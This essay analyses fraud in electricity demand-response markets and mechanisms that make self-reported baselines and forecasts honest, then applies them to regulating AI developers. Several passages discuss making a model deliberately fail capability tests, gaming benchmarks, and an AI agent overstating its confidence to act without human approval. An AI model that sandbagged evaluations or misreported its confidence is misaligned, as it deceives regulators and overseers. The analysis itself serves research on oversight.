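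Voltus also had a tool, named "Scranta", for collecting data from Ameren's website. It used the data to find sales leads and to register customers without their knowledge. One plant had told Voltus that it could not willingly cut any load, but Voltus registered it three years in a row. For the third year, Voltus sold the plant's capacity months after the plant had permanently closed. Voltus registered some of its real customers for more than they had agreed to. One had a contract estimate of 7.5 megawatts, and Voltus sold 21. When an employee asked about registering a 10-megawatt customer at 131 megawatts, Dixon advised holding off because it "would trigger phone calls".

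Voltus said in its defence that it had expected to sign up enough real customers before the capacity was due, and it did replace some of the false registrations. It also pointed to conversations with MISO staff, one of whom had confirmed in 2016 that an aggregator didn't have to show evidence of its contracts. The rules penalised failure to deliver in an emergency, but Voltus's staff discussed listing customers in two programmes at once so that MISO would not call on them in either.

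It isn't clear how the Voltus case came to light. The tipster who reported Ketchup Caddy also accused a second company, which FERC did not name, of registering customers without their agreement. The alleged method was similar enough to Voltus's that the same tip may have led to both cases, but this is a guess.

### American Efficient

The largest case involved energy efficiency rather than demand response. PJM and MISO have also paid for lasting cuts in consumption, such as those from more efficient refrigerators. American Efficient bought sales data from retailers including Lowe's and Home Depot, calculated how much electricity the products would save, and sold the savings as capacity. It paid as little as 12 cents per refrigerator, according to Inside Climate News' *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*. An investigation began about five years before the company's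 bankruptcy, after independent market monitors became sceptical of its business model and alerted FERC's staff.

On April 15, 2026, FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and give up about $410 million in profits. It found that the company had claimed credit for savings it played no role in producing. Some of the products were already on sale, and in customers' homes, before American Efficient had any agreement with the businesses that supplied the data. FERC's chairman, Swett (2026), noted in a concurring statement that the company also collected $26.9 million in bonuses for its supposed performance during a storm.

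American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It told the trade publication Utility Dive that PJM had reviewed and approved its participation more than 30 times in ten years. If so, PJM seems to have either accepted the business model or repeatedly failed to notice what was wrong with it. FERC counters that the company misled PJM, partly by not mentioning that two other grid operators had disqualified it.

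No court has yet decided who is right. When a company doesn't pay a penalty within 60 days, FERC has to sue in a federal district court, which considers the facts and the law afresh. American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on July 18, reporting liabilities of about $1.4 billion and assets of at most $10 million. Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order* found no sign of an enforcement suit in FERC's public records as of July 22. The company had also filed its own suit, arguing that FERC's procedure is unconstitutional. A judge refused to halt the procedure in November 2025, but the suit was still unresolved as of July 22. FERC's list still showed the penalty as pending in November 2026. Most of the money may never be paid, even though FERC also held the parent company liable.

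Informants and market monitors detect much of the cheating in these cases, and FERC also screens trading data itself. In the fiscal year to September 2025, its staff carried out 1,920 surveillance reviews of electricity markets, which led to 36 inquiries and 10 referrals for investigation, according to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025). The number of undetected false claims is unknown.

### Why MISO turned to physical tests

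Ordering customers to reduce consumption and then checking their meters would have exposed Ketchup Caddy's claims, as well as those Voltus made for customers who had never signed a contract. Neither group of customers knew they were supposed to cut back. A better baseline formula would not have stopped this, because it only improves the estimate of how much a customer cut back.

MISO moved towards this in stages. In 2019 it gave sellers a choice between carrying out a real test and accepting a larger penalty for failing to deliver. Ketchup Caddy then sold more capacity in 2020 and 2021 than it had before, presumably by accepting the larger penalty. A seller who expects never to be called on has little reason to care how large the penalty is. In October 2021 MISO began requiring aggregators to upload the signature pages of their contracts with customers.

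On November 17, 2025, FERC accepted even stricter testing rules, according to the law-firm blog Troutman Energy Report. Sellers must now meet stricter requirements to get a waiver from real tests. The rules are also stricter for testing customers who promise to drop to a fixed level of consumption rather than cut by a certain amount.

Tests would have been less useful against American Efficient, because the refrigerators existed and presumably did use less power than older models. FERC objected that people would have bought them anyway, which is the baseline problem again, and that the company had no control over the savings. Testing the appliances could not have settled either point. Checking the contracts would have helped establish whether the company had control, and MISO expelled it in 2021 for failing to show that it owned the resources or had rights to them.

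Sellers can also game a physical test. The owners of a power plant in Far Rockaway, New York, admitted in April 2026 that they had tested its summer capability in configurations that differed from expected operations, and had sold more capacity than one of its units could provide. They agreed to pay $185,000 in penalties and give up $626,642 in overpayments. Meta's LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick was a similar case. An auditor of AI models could guard against this by choosing the test conditions itself and checking that the model it tests is the one the developer releases. That would help against developers who claim too much, as the electricity companies did, but a developer that wants its model to look weak can still have it do badly on the test.

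## Letting customers report their own baseline

A programme that calculates baselines from past consumption gives customers a reason to waste power. The alternative is to ask each customer how much it expects to use and to make a false answer unprofitable.

Companies in Great Britain that trade their customers' flexibility already report baselines this way. Under the rules described in Faversham House's *All about that baseline* (2026), the default baseline is a ten-weekday average like California's, but these companies can nominate baselines that they have worked out by their own methods. They can also propose a new official method, but none has, because nominating a baseline is easier.

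British operators rely on checks to keep providers honest about their baselines. Electricity North West's *Baselining guidance* tells providers to nominate values that reflect normal operation and to summarise how they arrived at them. NESO, which runs the national electricity system, has worked on an algorithm to detect anomalies in submitted baselines. One warning sign is a baseline that correlates with the ideal response curve, presumably because this suggests the provider shaped its forecast around the service it was selling. These checks may catch crude misreporting, but a provider can still profit from a false baseline that looks normal.

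Muthirayan and colleagues designed a mechanism in which a customer who reports a false baseline loses money on average, even if nobody can tell that it is false. Each customer reports its baseline and its marginal utility, which is what one more kilowatt-hour is worth to it. The aggregator then picks at random which customers to call on to cut consumption. For every kilowatt-hour by which consumption falls below the reported baseline, a customer who was called on earns a reward, and one who wasn't pays a penalty. The evidence for the mechanism is proofs and simulations, not a trial with real customers.

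### Asking only for the baseline

Muthirayan and colleagues begin with a simpler version in which customers report only their baselines. They consider only the electricity that a customer is willing to give up for money. Suppose a household would use 5 kilowatt-hours of this electricity during an event, mostly for air conditioning. Each of the 5 kilowatt-hours is worth the same amount to the household, and any more would be worth nothing. Electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

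In their example, a kilowatt-hour is worth between 30 cents and $1.30, depending on the household. A household that gives one up loses that value but saves the 15 cents, so the most demanding household needs a reward of $1.15 to cut back. The aggregator doesn't know which households are demanding, so it has to offer everyone $1.15.

Suppose the household reports a baseline of 6 kilowatt-hours instead of 5. If the aggregator calls on it, the household switches everything off and earns an extra $1.15 for a kilowatt-hour it was never going to use. If the aggregator doesn't call on it, the household has promised to use 6 kilowatt-hours but needs only 5. It will either pay the penalty on the missing kilowatt-hour or buy the extra power for 15 cents and run an empty oven, whichever is cheaper.

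Let α be the probability that the aggregator calls on the household, *r* the reward per kilowatt-hour, and *c* the lesser of the penalty and the price of power. Inflating the baseline by one kilowatt-hour earns *r* with probability α and costs *c* otherwise, so honesty is the household's best choice if

α × *r* ≤ (1 − α) × *c*, which means α ≤ *c*/(*r* + *c*).

With *c* at $0.15 and *r* at $1.15, α can be at most 0.15/1.30, or 11.5%. If the aggregator calls on the household 10% of the time, each false kilowatt-hour earns 11.5 cents on average and costs 13.5 cents. At 20%, each earns 23 cents and costs 12, so the household would report the highest baseline the programme accepts.

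A larger penalty doesn't raise the limit on α. If the penalty were $10 per kilowatt-hour, the household would avoid it by burning the power for 15 cents, and α still couldn't exceed 11.5%. A penalty below 15 cents would lower the limit, because paying it would cost the household less than burning power to support the lie.

Understating the baseline doesn't help either. A household that reports 4 kilowatt-hours loses $1.15 if the aggregator calls on it and gains nothing if the aggregator doesn't, since there is no reward for using more than it reported.

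The same reasoning applies to a household away on holiday. If it reports its usual 5 kilowatt-hours, it will probably not get a call, and it will then either owe the penalty on all 5 or have to leave appliances running in an empty house. Its best choice is to report that it won't use any power.

The drawback of this version is its cost. Twenty households that each give up 5 kilowatt-hours reduce demand by 100 kilowatt-hours. But if the aggregator can call on each household only 11.5% of the time, it has to recruit about 173 of them to have 20 available on average. Muthirayan and colleagues assume that it costs $2 to recruit a household and that each household takes part in ten events. Recruitment then adds about 35 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour saved. The $1.15 reward and about a cent for overshooting the target bring the total to $1.51.

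### Setting each reward from other customers' reports

Most households would accept much less than $1.15, but the aggregator can't pay them less without knowing what power is worth to them. It could ask, but if each household's reward depended on its own answer, every household would claim that its power was very valuable. The full mechanism avoids this by basing each household's reward on the other households' reports, as a second-price auction does.

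An example with six households shows how this works. Each can give up 5 kilowatt-hours, and the aggregator needs 10. Their values per kilowatt-hour are:

| Household | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $1.20 |

The aggregator sorts the households by the values they report. The cheapest two, A and B, can meet the target together, so they form the "core" of the first group. The next two, C and D, form its "header". The aggregator doesn't call on the header when it selects this group, but it uses the header's reports to set prices.

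To find A's reward, the aggregator works out that it would have called on B and C from the group if A hadn't taken part. It takes the higher of their values, 80 cents, and subtracts the 15 cents that A saves on its electricity bill. A's reward is therefore 65 cents per kilowatt-hour, although A would have cut back for 25 cents.

If A exaggerates its value slightly by reporting 70 cents, it stays in the core and its reward is still 65 cents. If it reports more than 80 cents, it drops out of the core and, as far as it knows, loses the chance of a reward. C could get into the core by reporting 50 cents, but its reward would then depend on A and B and would be only 45 cents. C needs 65 cents, so it would gain nothing.

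The limit on α still applies, but it is less strict when rewards are lower. With a reward of 65 cents, the aggregator can call on A up to 0.15/0.80 of the time, or 18.75%. C and D are also the core of a second group, with E and F as its header. The rewards in this group are higher, so the aggregator selects it less often. The aggregator keeps forming groups until their selection probabilities add up to at least 100%, so it can always select one when an event occurs.

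Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues note in *Baseline Estimation and Scheduling for Demand Response* that an honest household never loses by joining. If the aggregator calls on the household to cut its use, the household can carry on as normal whenever the reward is too low. If it isn't called, it uses what it reported and pays no penalty.

In simulations with the same prices and a 100-kilowatt-hour target, the full mechanism costs $0.84 per kilowatt-hour saved. Muthirayan and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with self-reported baselines and this kind of reward and penalty can cost less than about $0.71, which is what an aggregator would pay if it knew every household's value and offered each one the least it would accept. (They print the figure as $0.68 in one place, but their formula gives $0.71.)

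The proof for the full mechanism guarantees much less than the simulations suggest. With the same inputs, it shows only that the cost is at most about $1.45, barely below the simpler version's $1.51. The mechanism also does less well with small customers. If each household can give up only 1 kilowatt-hour, the simulated cost rises to $1.97, against a lower bound of $1.43, because each $2 spent on recruitment buys a smaller reduction.

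### What customers must know, and what they must not

The proof that honest reporting is always best applies to customers who don't know how the aggregator forms the groups. They know how it sets the rewards and how likely a call is, but they don't know that the header of one group is the core of the next.

In the example, A earns 40 cents more per kilowatt-hour than it needs whenever the aggregator calls on it, which happens 18.75% of the time, for an average profit of 7.5 cents. If A knows the sorting rule, it can report 85 cents and move into the core of the second group, where its reward is 95 cents. The aggregator then calls on it only 13.6% of the time, but its average profit rises to 9.5 cents. The same is true of any household that could move into a group with a higher reward, because the reward always rises by enough to make up for the rarer calls.

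In an appendix, Muthirayan and colleagues modify the mechanism so that the chance of a call falls faster from one group to the next. They prove that customers then do best by reporting honestly, even if they know the whole procedure. But their cost figures are for the original mechanism, with its hidden sorting rule. A regulator would probably need the modified one, because regulators normally have to publish their rules and the companies they regulate have the resources to study them.

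Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022), in *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, point out that this mechanism and similar ones also assume that customers know their baselines and costs with certainty a day ahead. A household whose air conditioning use depends on tomorrow's temperature doesn't know its baseline with certainty. Muthirayan and colleagues suggest that customers could report a forecast along with how strongly their consumption depends on temperature, but they leave the general case open.

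### When the extra power is worth something

Muthirayan and colleagues also assume that a customer values every kilowatt-hour up to the baseline equally and places no value on power beyond it. They made this assumption because customers with more realistic preferences would have to report far more than two numbers.

The assumption overstates how much a household loses by telling a small lie. As with customers who inflate an average of past days, a household that uses slightly more power than usual loses almost nothing, because it benefits somewhat from the extra cooling. So *c* starts near zero and rises as the lie gets bigger.

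In *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018) analyse a contract in which customers report their own baseline. If the aggregator doesn't call on a customer to cut its use, the customer pays for its reported baseline or its actual consumption, whichever is larger. Customers also state how much they will use if called, and pay a penalty for missing that figure.

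Suppose that each extra kilowatt-hour is worth γ less to the customer than the one before. Once it has inflated its baseline by *x*, a little more inflation costs it γ*x* per kilowatt-hour. It stops when the expected gain equals the expected cost, which happens at

*x* = α*r*/(γ(1 − α)).

The over-report is zero only if α is zero. In Vuelvas and colleagues' example, power costs 26 cents, the reward is 30 cents, γ is 5 cents and the true baseline is 8 kilowatt-hours. With a 10% chance of a call, the formula gives an over-report of two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, or about 8%. (They say 11%, which seems to be the value of α/(1 − α) alone.) If the chance of a call exceeds 46%, the customer reports the maximum. This is the same limit as before, *c*/(*r* + *c*), with *c* equal to the full price of power.

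The aggregator can make reports almost perfectly honest by calling on each customer very rarely, but then customers have little reason to join. Without the contract, a customer in the example gets a net benefit of $1.60 from its electricity. With a 10% chance of a call, the contract adds only 10 cents, and this gain shrinks towards zero as calls become rarer.

Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, reach a similar result for customers who can't predict their consumption exactly. Their programme asks only for a baseline, partly because customers may not know what a kilowatt-hour is worth to them. The penalty grows with the square of the deviation from the reported baseline, and the average inflation is

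(*d* + λ) × α*r*/(1 − α).

Here λ gets smaller as the penalty gets harsher, and *d* is 1/γ, so *d* is larger for customers who can easily find a use for extra power. The operator can bring λ close to zero with a very harsh penalty, but it can't change *d*. The remaining inflation is exactly the inflation in the contract of Vuelvas and colleagues.

This is still much better than averaging past consumption. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues calculate that California's method, with its same-day adjustment, inflates baselines by more than *d* × *r*. With a 10% chance of a call and a harsh penalty, self-reporting cuts that inflation to about a ninth or less. They add that a control group would have the same weakness as California's method if the programme also adjusted the baseline for consumption just before the event.

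When consumption is uncertain, a harsh penalty may deter honest customers from joining, because they have to pay if they happen to use less than they predicted. The operator can fix this by waiving the penalty for deviations up to some size ε. If ε is large enough to cover a customer's normal variation, joining can't leave the customer worse off on average. But customers can also use the waiver to inflate their reported baselines by up to ε more.

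### Falsification cost

In all these versions, a customer that inflates its baseline and doesn't get a call must either buy power it doesn't much want or pay a penalty, because the meter shows whether it used as much as it said it would. Economists call this kind of expense a falsification cost, which is what a participant must spend to make the measurements match a false report.

The idea originated outside electricity. Lacker's *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* studies two parties who share a risk when one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. In the best contracts that prevent falsification, the terms are the same over a range of low outcomes, and above that range they change by less than the outcome does. Limiting the chance of a call has a similar effect in demand response by keeping the expected reward for a false kilowatt-hour below its cost.

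Preventing every lie isn't always worthwhile. According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Lacker and Weinberg showed in 1989 that contracts which lead to some falsification can do better than contracts which rule it out. The minimal programme involves a similar trade-off. Its operator could reduce baseline inflation further by calling on each customer less often, but would then have to recruit more customers to get the same reduction in demand.

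Falsification costs can also depend on the direction of the lie and on who tells it. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models an employer that chooses among applicants who report their own quality. Applicants can understate their quality at no cost, but overstating it has a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration and is lower for applicants who are better at manipulation.

If lying itself carries no penalty, people need some other reason to be honest. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and can cheat freely. The teacher can call a limited number of them into class and check what they can really do. Honesty can still be each student's best choice, but only because of these checks.

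Self-reporting has no such check on the true baseline, so it stops working as *c* falls. A household with a battery, for example, could support a false baseline by storing the extra power and using it later, losing only the energy wasted in storage and some of the battery's life. Suppose this loss is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. With the reward still at $1.15, the highest workable chance of a call falls from 11.5% to 0.01/1.16, or 0.86%. To have 20 households available on average, the aggregator would need to recruit about 2,320, and recruitment alone would cost $4.64 for every kilowatt-hour saved. If *c* were zero, the limit would be zero too, and any chance of a call would give every household a reason to lie.

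No published work seems to apply this limit to AI developers, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A developer that makes a false report needs evidence to match it, such as test results or records of computer use. The maximum fine for a false statement matters only if producing that evidence is expensive or likely to fail. If the developer can produce the evidence cheaply and reliably, it will, just as the household would run an empty oven to avoid a $10 penalty.

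A regulator also lacks the aggregator's main tool, which is to call on only a few customers so that most false baselines cost money and earn nothing. If a regulator gives lighter duties to every developer that reports a weak model, every false report is rewarded. Honesty then requires *c* to be at least as large as the whole gain from lying. In the invented example from the second section, where a developer gained $50 million by calling a highly capable model ordinary, the evidence for that false claim would have to cost at least $50 million to produce. How much would it cost a developer to make a strong model look weak, or a large training run look small?

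## Paying for forecasts that are checked later

A household may not know today how much power it will use tomorrow afternoon, but it may well know how likely different amounts are. The mechanisms in the previous section require a single figure. Satchidanandan and colleagues designed one in which customers submit a probability distribution the day before, which is then checked against what they report on the day. A regulator could similarly ask an AI developer to forecast, before an audit, how likely its model is to pass each test.

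### What honest bids cost

Their design builds on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which is in the same family as the bridge payments in the first section. Suppose a grid operator needs to cut demand by 2 megawatt-hours, and three customers can each cut one. The cut would cost a cold store $50, a laundry $80 and a foundry $120. Each customer bids a cost, and the operator picks the two lowest bids. It pays each winner the amount that the other customers' total costs would rise without that winner.

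If the cold store did not take part, the laundry and the foundry would make the cuts, at a cost of $200. When it does, the others' only cost is the laundry's $80, so the cold store receives $120. The same calculation gives the laundry $170 − $50, also $120.

No customer gains by bidding above or below its true cost. The cold store gets $120 whatever it bids below $120, and if it bid higher it would lose the sale and a $70 profit. The foundry could win by bidding $70, but it would then receive $80 for a cut that costs it $120.

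The operator pays $240 for cuts that cost $130, and it spends the extra $110 to learn the true costs. If it paid winners only what they bid, the cold store would bid just under $120. As with the bridge, the budget may not balance. An operator that can recover only $200 from its other customers is $40 short.

VCG also protects only against customers who lie alone. By bidding $500, the foundry would raise both winners' payments to $500 and lose nothing itself. A company that owned the foundry and the cold store would make that bid.

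### A forecast the day before and a report on the day

Satchidanandan and colleagues drop the example's assumption that customers know their costs when they bid. Customer *i*'s type on day *l* consists of its baseline and what a cut would cost it that day. The day before, the customer knows only the probability distribution of its type, and it reports that distribution to the operator. On day *l*, it learns its type and reports that too, and either report can be false.

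The operator has to schedule a slow generator the day before, and it can buy power from a fast reserve on the day. It chooses the generator's output and a rule for how much each customer must cut, so as to minimise the expected total cost

W = E[generator's cost + reserve's cost + Σ cᵢ],

where cᵢ is customer *i*'s cost of cutting. Write W\* for the lowest achievable value and W\*₋ᵢ for the lowest value without customer *i*. Each customer must then consume its reported baseline minus its assigned cut. The meter can confirm that it did, but a customer with an inflated baseline could pass this check without making the full cut.

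The payment has two parts. One depends only on the forecasts:

W\*₋ᵢ − (W\* − E[cᵢ]).

This is the VCG payment. In the example, where nothing is uncertain, the cold store's is 200 − (130 − 50) = $120. The other part adjusts the payment on the day:

cᵢ(*l*) − E[cᵢ] − J(*l*) × (1 if the customer fails a check, otherwise 0),

where cᵢ(*l*) is the cost that follows from the customer's report on day *l*. A customer therefore receives more on days when it reports that cutting is expensive. On its own, this would invite it to report high costs every day, and the penalty J(*l*) is there to prevent that.

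To decide who pays the penalty, the operator compares how often a customer has reported each type with how often it said it would:

*f*(*l*) = (share of the first *l* days with that report) − (forecast probability).

The customer fails if the gap in either direction reaches a tolerance *r*(*l*) for any type. Another check tests whether the customer's reports are statistically independent of other customers' reports. Without this check, a customer could keep its overall frequencies right while timing its lies according to what others report.

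The tolerance has to shrink to zero, or small lies would stay within it forever. But it must also satisfy

*r*(*l*) ≥ √( ln(2*l*^(1+γ)) / (2*l*) )

for some positive number γ. Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022), in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, explain why. An honest customer's frequencies also differ from its forecast by chance, and the difference typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*l*. If the tolerance shrank at the same rate, honest customers would keep failing at a constant rate. Because it shrinks slightly more slowly, they fail only a finite number of times. The penalty must grow faster than the number of days, so that a customer who keeps failing loses an unlimited amount on average.

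Suppose a customer truthfully forecasts that cutting electricity use will be expensive on half of all days, then reports high costs on 80% of them. With γ at 0.1 and the tightest tolerance allowed, the customer starts failing the check after about 24 days. Smaller lies take longer to catch because the tolerance shrinks slowly, from 17 percentage points after 100 days to 6 after 1,000.

The main theorem says that, with probability one,

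uᵢ(honest, others) ≥ uᵢ(any other strategy, others),

where uᵢ is the customer's average payoff over an endless series of days. This holds whatever the other customers do, as long as they avoid strategies that could cost them an unlimited amount on average. Honest customers also never lose on average, provided that adding a customer never raises the lowest achievable cost. If everyone is honest, the average total cost is as low as possible. A strategy counts as honest if the forecast is true and the daily reports are true on all but a vanishing share of days.

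Unlike the mechanisms in the previous section, this one allows customers' costs to take any form. But the proof assumes that each customer's type is independent from day to day and independent of other customers' types, and that its distribution rarely changes. A heatwave raises many baselines at once, so honest customers' reports would move together and could fail the independence check. This is an inference from the formulas, but it is worrying because events tend to fall on hot days. An operator could perhaps ask for a separate forecast for each kind of weather.

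Satchidanandan and colleagues also simulated 10,000 customers over 1,000 days. Offering everyone a fixed rebate per unit of reduction cost almost three times as much in total as their mechanism, even though the simulated operator knew every customer's true baseline in the rebate scheme. However, the simulation assumed honest reporting under their mechanism, so it shows how valuable honest reports are, while the argument that customers would give them depends on the theorem.

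The repeated checks would work poorly for AI because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last. After ten models, the same tolerance would still be 40 percentage points, so a regulator needs a payment that works on a single forecast.

### Scoring a single forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened. Suppose a developer states a probability *p* that its model will pass a test of hacking ability, and an auditor then runs the test. Let *y* be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The quadratic rule gives the developer a score of

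S(*p*, *y*) = 1 − (*y* − *p*)²,

and the regulator pays a fixed sum per point.

By the definition in Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Let *q* be the probability the developer really believes. Its expected score is

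*q*(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*²) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The forecast *p* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and lowers the score otherwise. The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper. A developer that believes its model has a 90% chance of passing expects a score of 0.91 if it reports 90% and 0.75 if it reports 50%.

Squaring the error matters because a rule that paid 1 − |*y* − *p*| would give the same developer an average of 0.82 for an honest forecast and 0.90 for claiming that a pass was certain.

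No published work seems to propose paying developers this way for forecasts of audit results, so this application is an inference. It has some appeal because the regulator doesn't need its own estimate of what the model can do, and a developer that is unsure about its own model can say so without losing by it. But small lies cost the developer little. At $1 million per point, it loses $10,000 on average by overstating the probability by 10 percentage points.

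### When the forecaster controls the result

The proof treats *q* as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy explicitly stated this assumption in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. A developer, however, can influence a test of its own model.

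The developer with a 90% chance of passing expects a score of 0.91 if it forecasts honestly. If it forecasts certain failure and then makes the model fail, it scores 1. At $1 million per point, the regulator would pay it an extra $90,000 for sabotaging the test. The gain from sabotage is largest, at 0.25 points, when the true chance of passing is 50%.

The developer's forecast is also perfectly accurate, because the developer predicted that the model would fail and it did. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. This forecast meets that standard, but the regulator learns nothing from it about what the model can do.

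An electricity customer could try the same trick. Suppose the bakery from the first section has a 90% chance of using more than 80 kilowatt-hours between four and five o'clock, and the operator pays $10 per point. The bakery could forecast low use and switch off its ovens, but it would lose an hour's baking to earn an extra 90 cents. A developer that makes its model fail on purpose loses almost nothing, because the model keeps its abilities.

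There is good evidence that people manipulate outcomes they have bet on when this is cheap enough. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied bets on the website Polymarket about whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Bettors could move the price by trading Bitcoin just before the bet closed. Normally, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. It lost 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of trading in the last ten seconds went against it. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million from bets with such bursts. The paper identified these accounts by their profits, so it has no direct proof of intent.

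In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the bets on the average price over the last 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second burst to a sixth. Dai and colleagues applied the same test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 suspect accounts, which had made $7.4 million. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. So the manipulation largely stopped once it became more expensive, as expected from the falsification-cost argument in the previous section. Averaging over more test items probably wouldn't do the same for AI audits, because a developer can fail a thousand items on purpose almost as easily as one.

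Another approach is to change the scoring rule. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) considered markets in which employees bet on whether their company will release a product successfully, and some may therefore gain by sabotaging it. They characterised all the proper scoring rules that avoid rewarding such actions. For an AI test, such a rule must never pay the developer more for a failure than for a pass, whatever it forecast. The quadratic rule doesn't meet this condition, but adding one point for every pass fixes that, and the rule remains proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. An honest developer with probability *q* of passing then expects 1 + *q*², which is 1.81 at *q* = 0.9, while one that forecasts failure and fails on purpose still earns 1.

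This gets expensive once the developer also gains from looking weak. In the second section's invented example, the developer stood to gain $50 million by calling a highly capable model ordinary. To outweigh that, each point would have to be worth about $62 million, and the regulator would pay the honest developer about $112 million on average. These payments would also reward the developer for building a model that is good at hacking. Rules of this kind cost more with more forecasters. Shi and colleagues showed that with *n* forecasters, the payer may need to pay up to *n* times as much as when the forecasters cannot affect the outcome, according to Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*.

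### Scores that also decide permissions

Even a developer that never tampers with a test has a reason to misreport if its forecast affects what it is allowed to do. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse an AI agent that states its confidence before acting and may act without human approval if that confidence is high enough. It earns a score for accuracy and a reward for acting. They prove that any approval rule that depends on the stated confidence removes strict properness, the property that an agent maximises its expected payoff only by reporting its true confidence.

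The same arithmetic applies to a developer. Let G be the value of getting approval, K the payment per point, *t* the probability it must state to get approval, and *p* the lower probability it believes. Under the quadratic rule, lying pays when

G > K(*t* − *p*)².

Suppose that to get approval worth $50 million, a developer must report a 95% probability that its model's safeguards will hold in a test, but it believes the probability is 85%. The regulator would have to pay $5 billion per point to make honesty the better choice. The same formula applies if the developer wants to look weak to escape duties and so reports a probability that is too low.

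Detecting an exaggeration afterwards takes a lot of data. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. By their bound, about 600 independent outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with error rates of 5%, and an exaggeration of 5 points takes four times as many. In an experiment with 540 configurations, language models behaved consistently with all five of the paper's hypotheses. Lovén and colleagues suggest two remedies, commitment and a separation of roles, which keep reports honest by giving the agent less than full autonomy.

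Wüthrich and colleagues reach a similar result for human experts. In their example, a city asks climate scientists about the risk of an extreme storm before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers, and some of the scientists own property that the barriers would affect. No payment scheme makes the city's decision always match the one it would take if it knew what they really believed. In the worst case, the decision is off by at least

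(γ/β) × sensitivity,

where γ is now the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, and sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to their beliefs. If spending rises in a straight line with the experts' average estimate, halving the slope cuts the distortion to about a quarter. For AI, this counts in favour of duties that rise gradually with a forecast, although a gradual rule also responds less when a model really is dangerous.

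Their result is more hopeful when the outside interest is a bribe, because a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable, and the decision can then match the experts' true beliefs exactly. This might help with independent evaluators, whom a developer would have to pay to misreport. It doesn't help with the developer's own forecasts, because the developer has an interest in the decision even without a bribe.

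A regulator could perhaps also have several evaluators compete as forecasters. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between forecasters removes their incentive to influence the decision. But this competition wouldn't stop the developer from tampering with the test they are all forecasting.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models forecasts that shift the probability of the event, with fines for lies caught by audits that are more likely to catch bigger lies. Unless the true probability is exactly 50%, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal, however large the fine. As a lie gets smaller, the expected fine shrinks faster than the gain from shifting the outcome, which is proportional to the lie. Suppose the true probability is 90% and a forecast moves it a fifth of the way towards the forecast value. If the expected fine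 equals the squared difference between the forecast and 90%, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is 95%. A fine five times as large lowers it to 91.4%.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit penalty alone. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, and honesty minimises the expected fine. A developer would also have to gain little or nothing from looking weak, since a flat fee doesn't remove that incentive. The auditor must also be able to find out the true probability, for instance by obtaining the developer's internal documents, because the auditor can't tell from a failed test whether the model could have passed.

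## Reports of compute use, the closest parallel

A report of compute use is easier to check than a report of capability, because a developer can easily fail a capability test on purpose but can't train a large model without running thousands of chips for weeks or months. Of the things a developer might report, compute use is also the most similar to a customer's electricity consumption.

Compute is measured in FLOP and can be added up, so two training runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP use 10²⁵ in total. The number and type of chips in a data centre limit how much compute it can perform in a month. Using the chips costs money, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $2 an hour for an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. The paper also compares compute with a developer's other inputs. Data and algorithms take up very little physical space, and water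 has countless other uses. But high-end AI chips are bulky and fairly specialised, so an inspector can count them without prying into much else.

The parallel is weakest in measurement, because an electricity meter records kilowatt-hours directly, but no simple outside instrument records FLOP. As Baker and colleagues note, a chip can run at below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the job and the code. Chip-hours are much easier to count, and cloud companies already bill for them, but converting them to FLOP requires an estimate.

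### Two ways to estimate training compute

In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. The hardware-based one is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the seconds they ran, H their peak operations per second and U the average share of that peak they achieved, called utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

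The architecture-based method counts the operations that the training mathematically requires. For many large language models this is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

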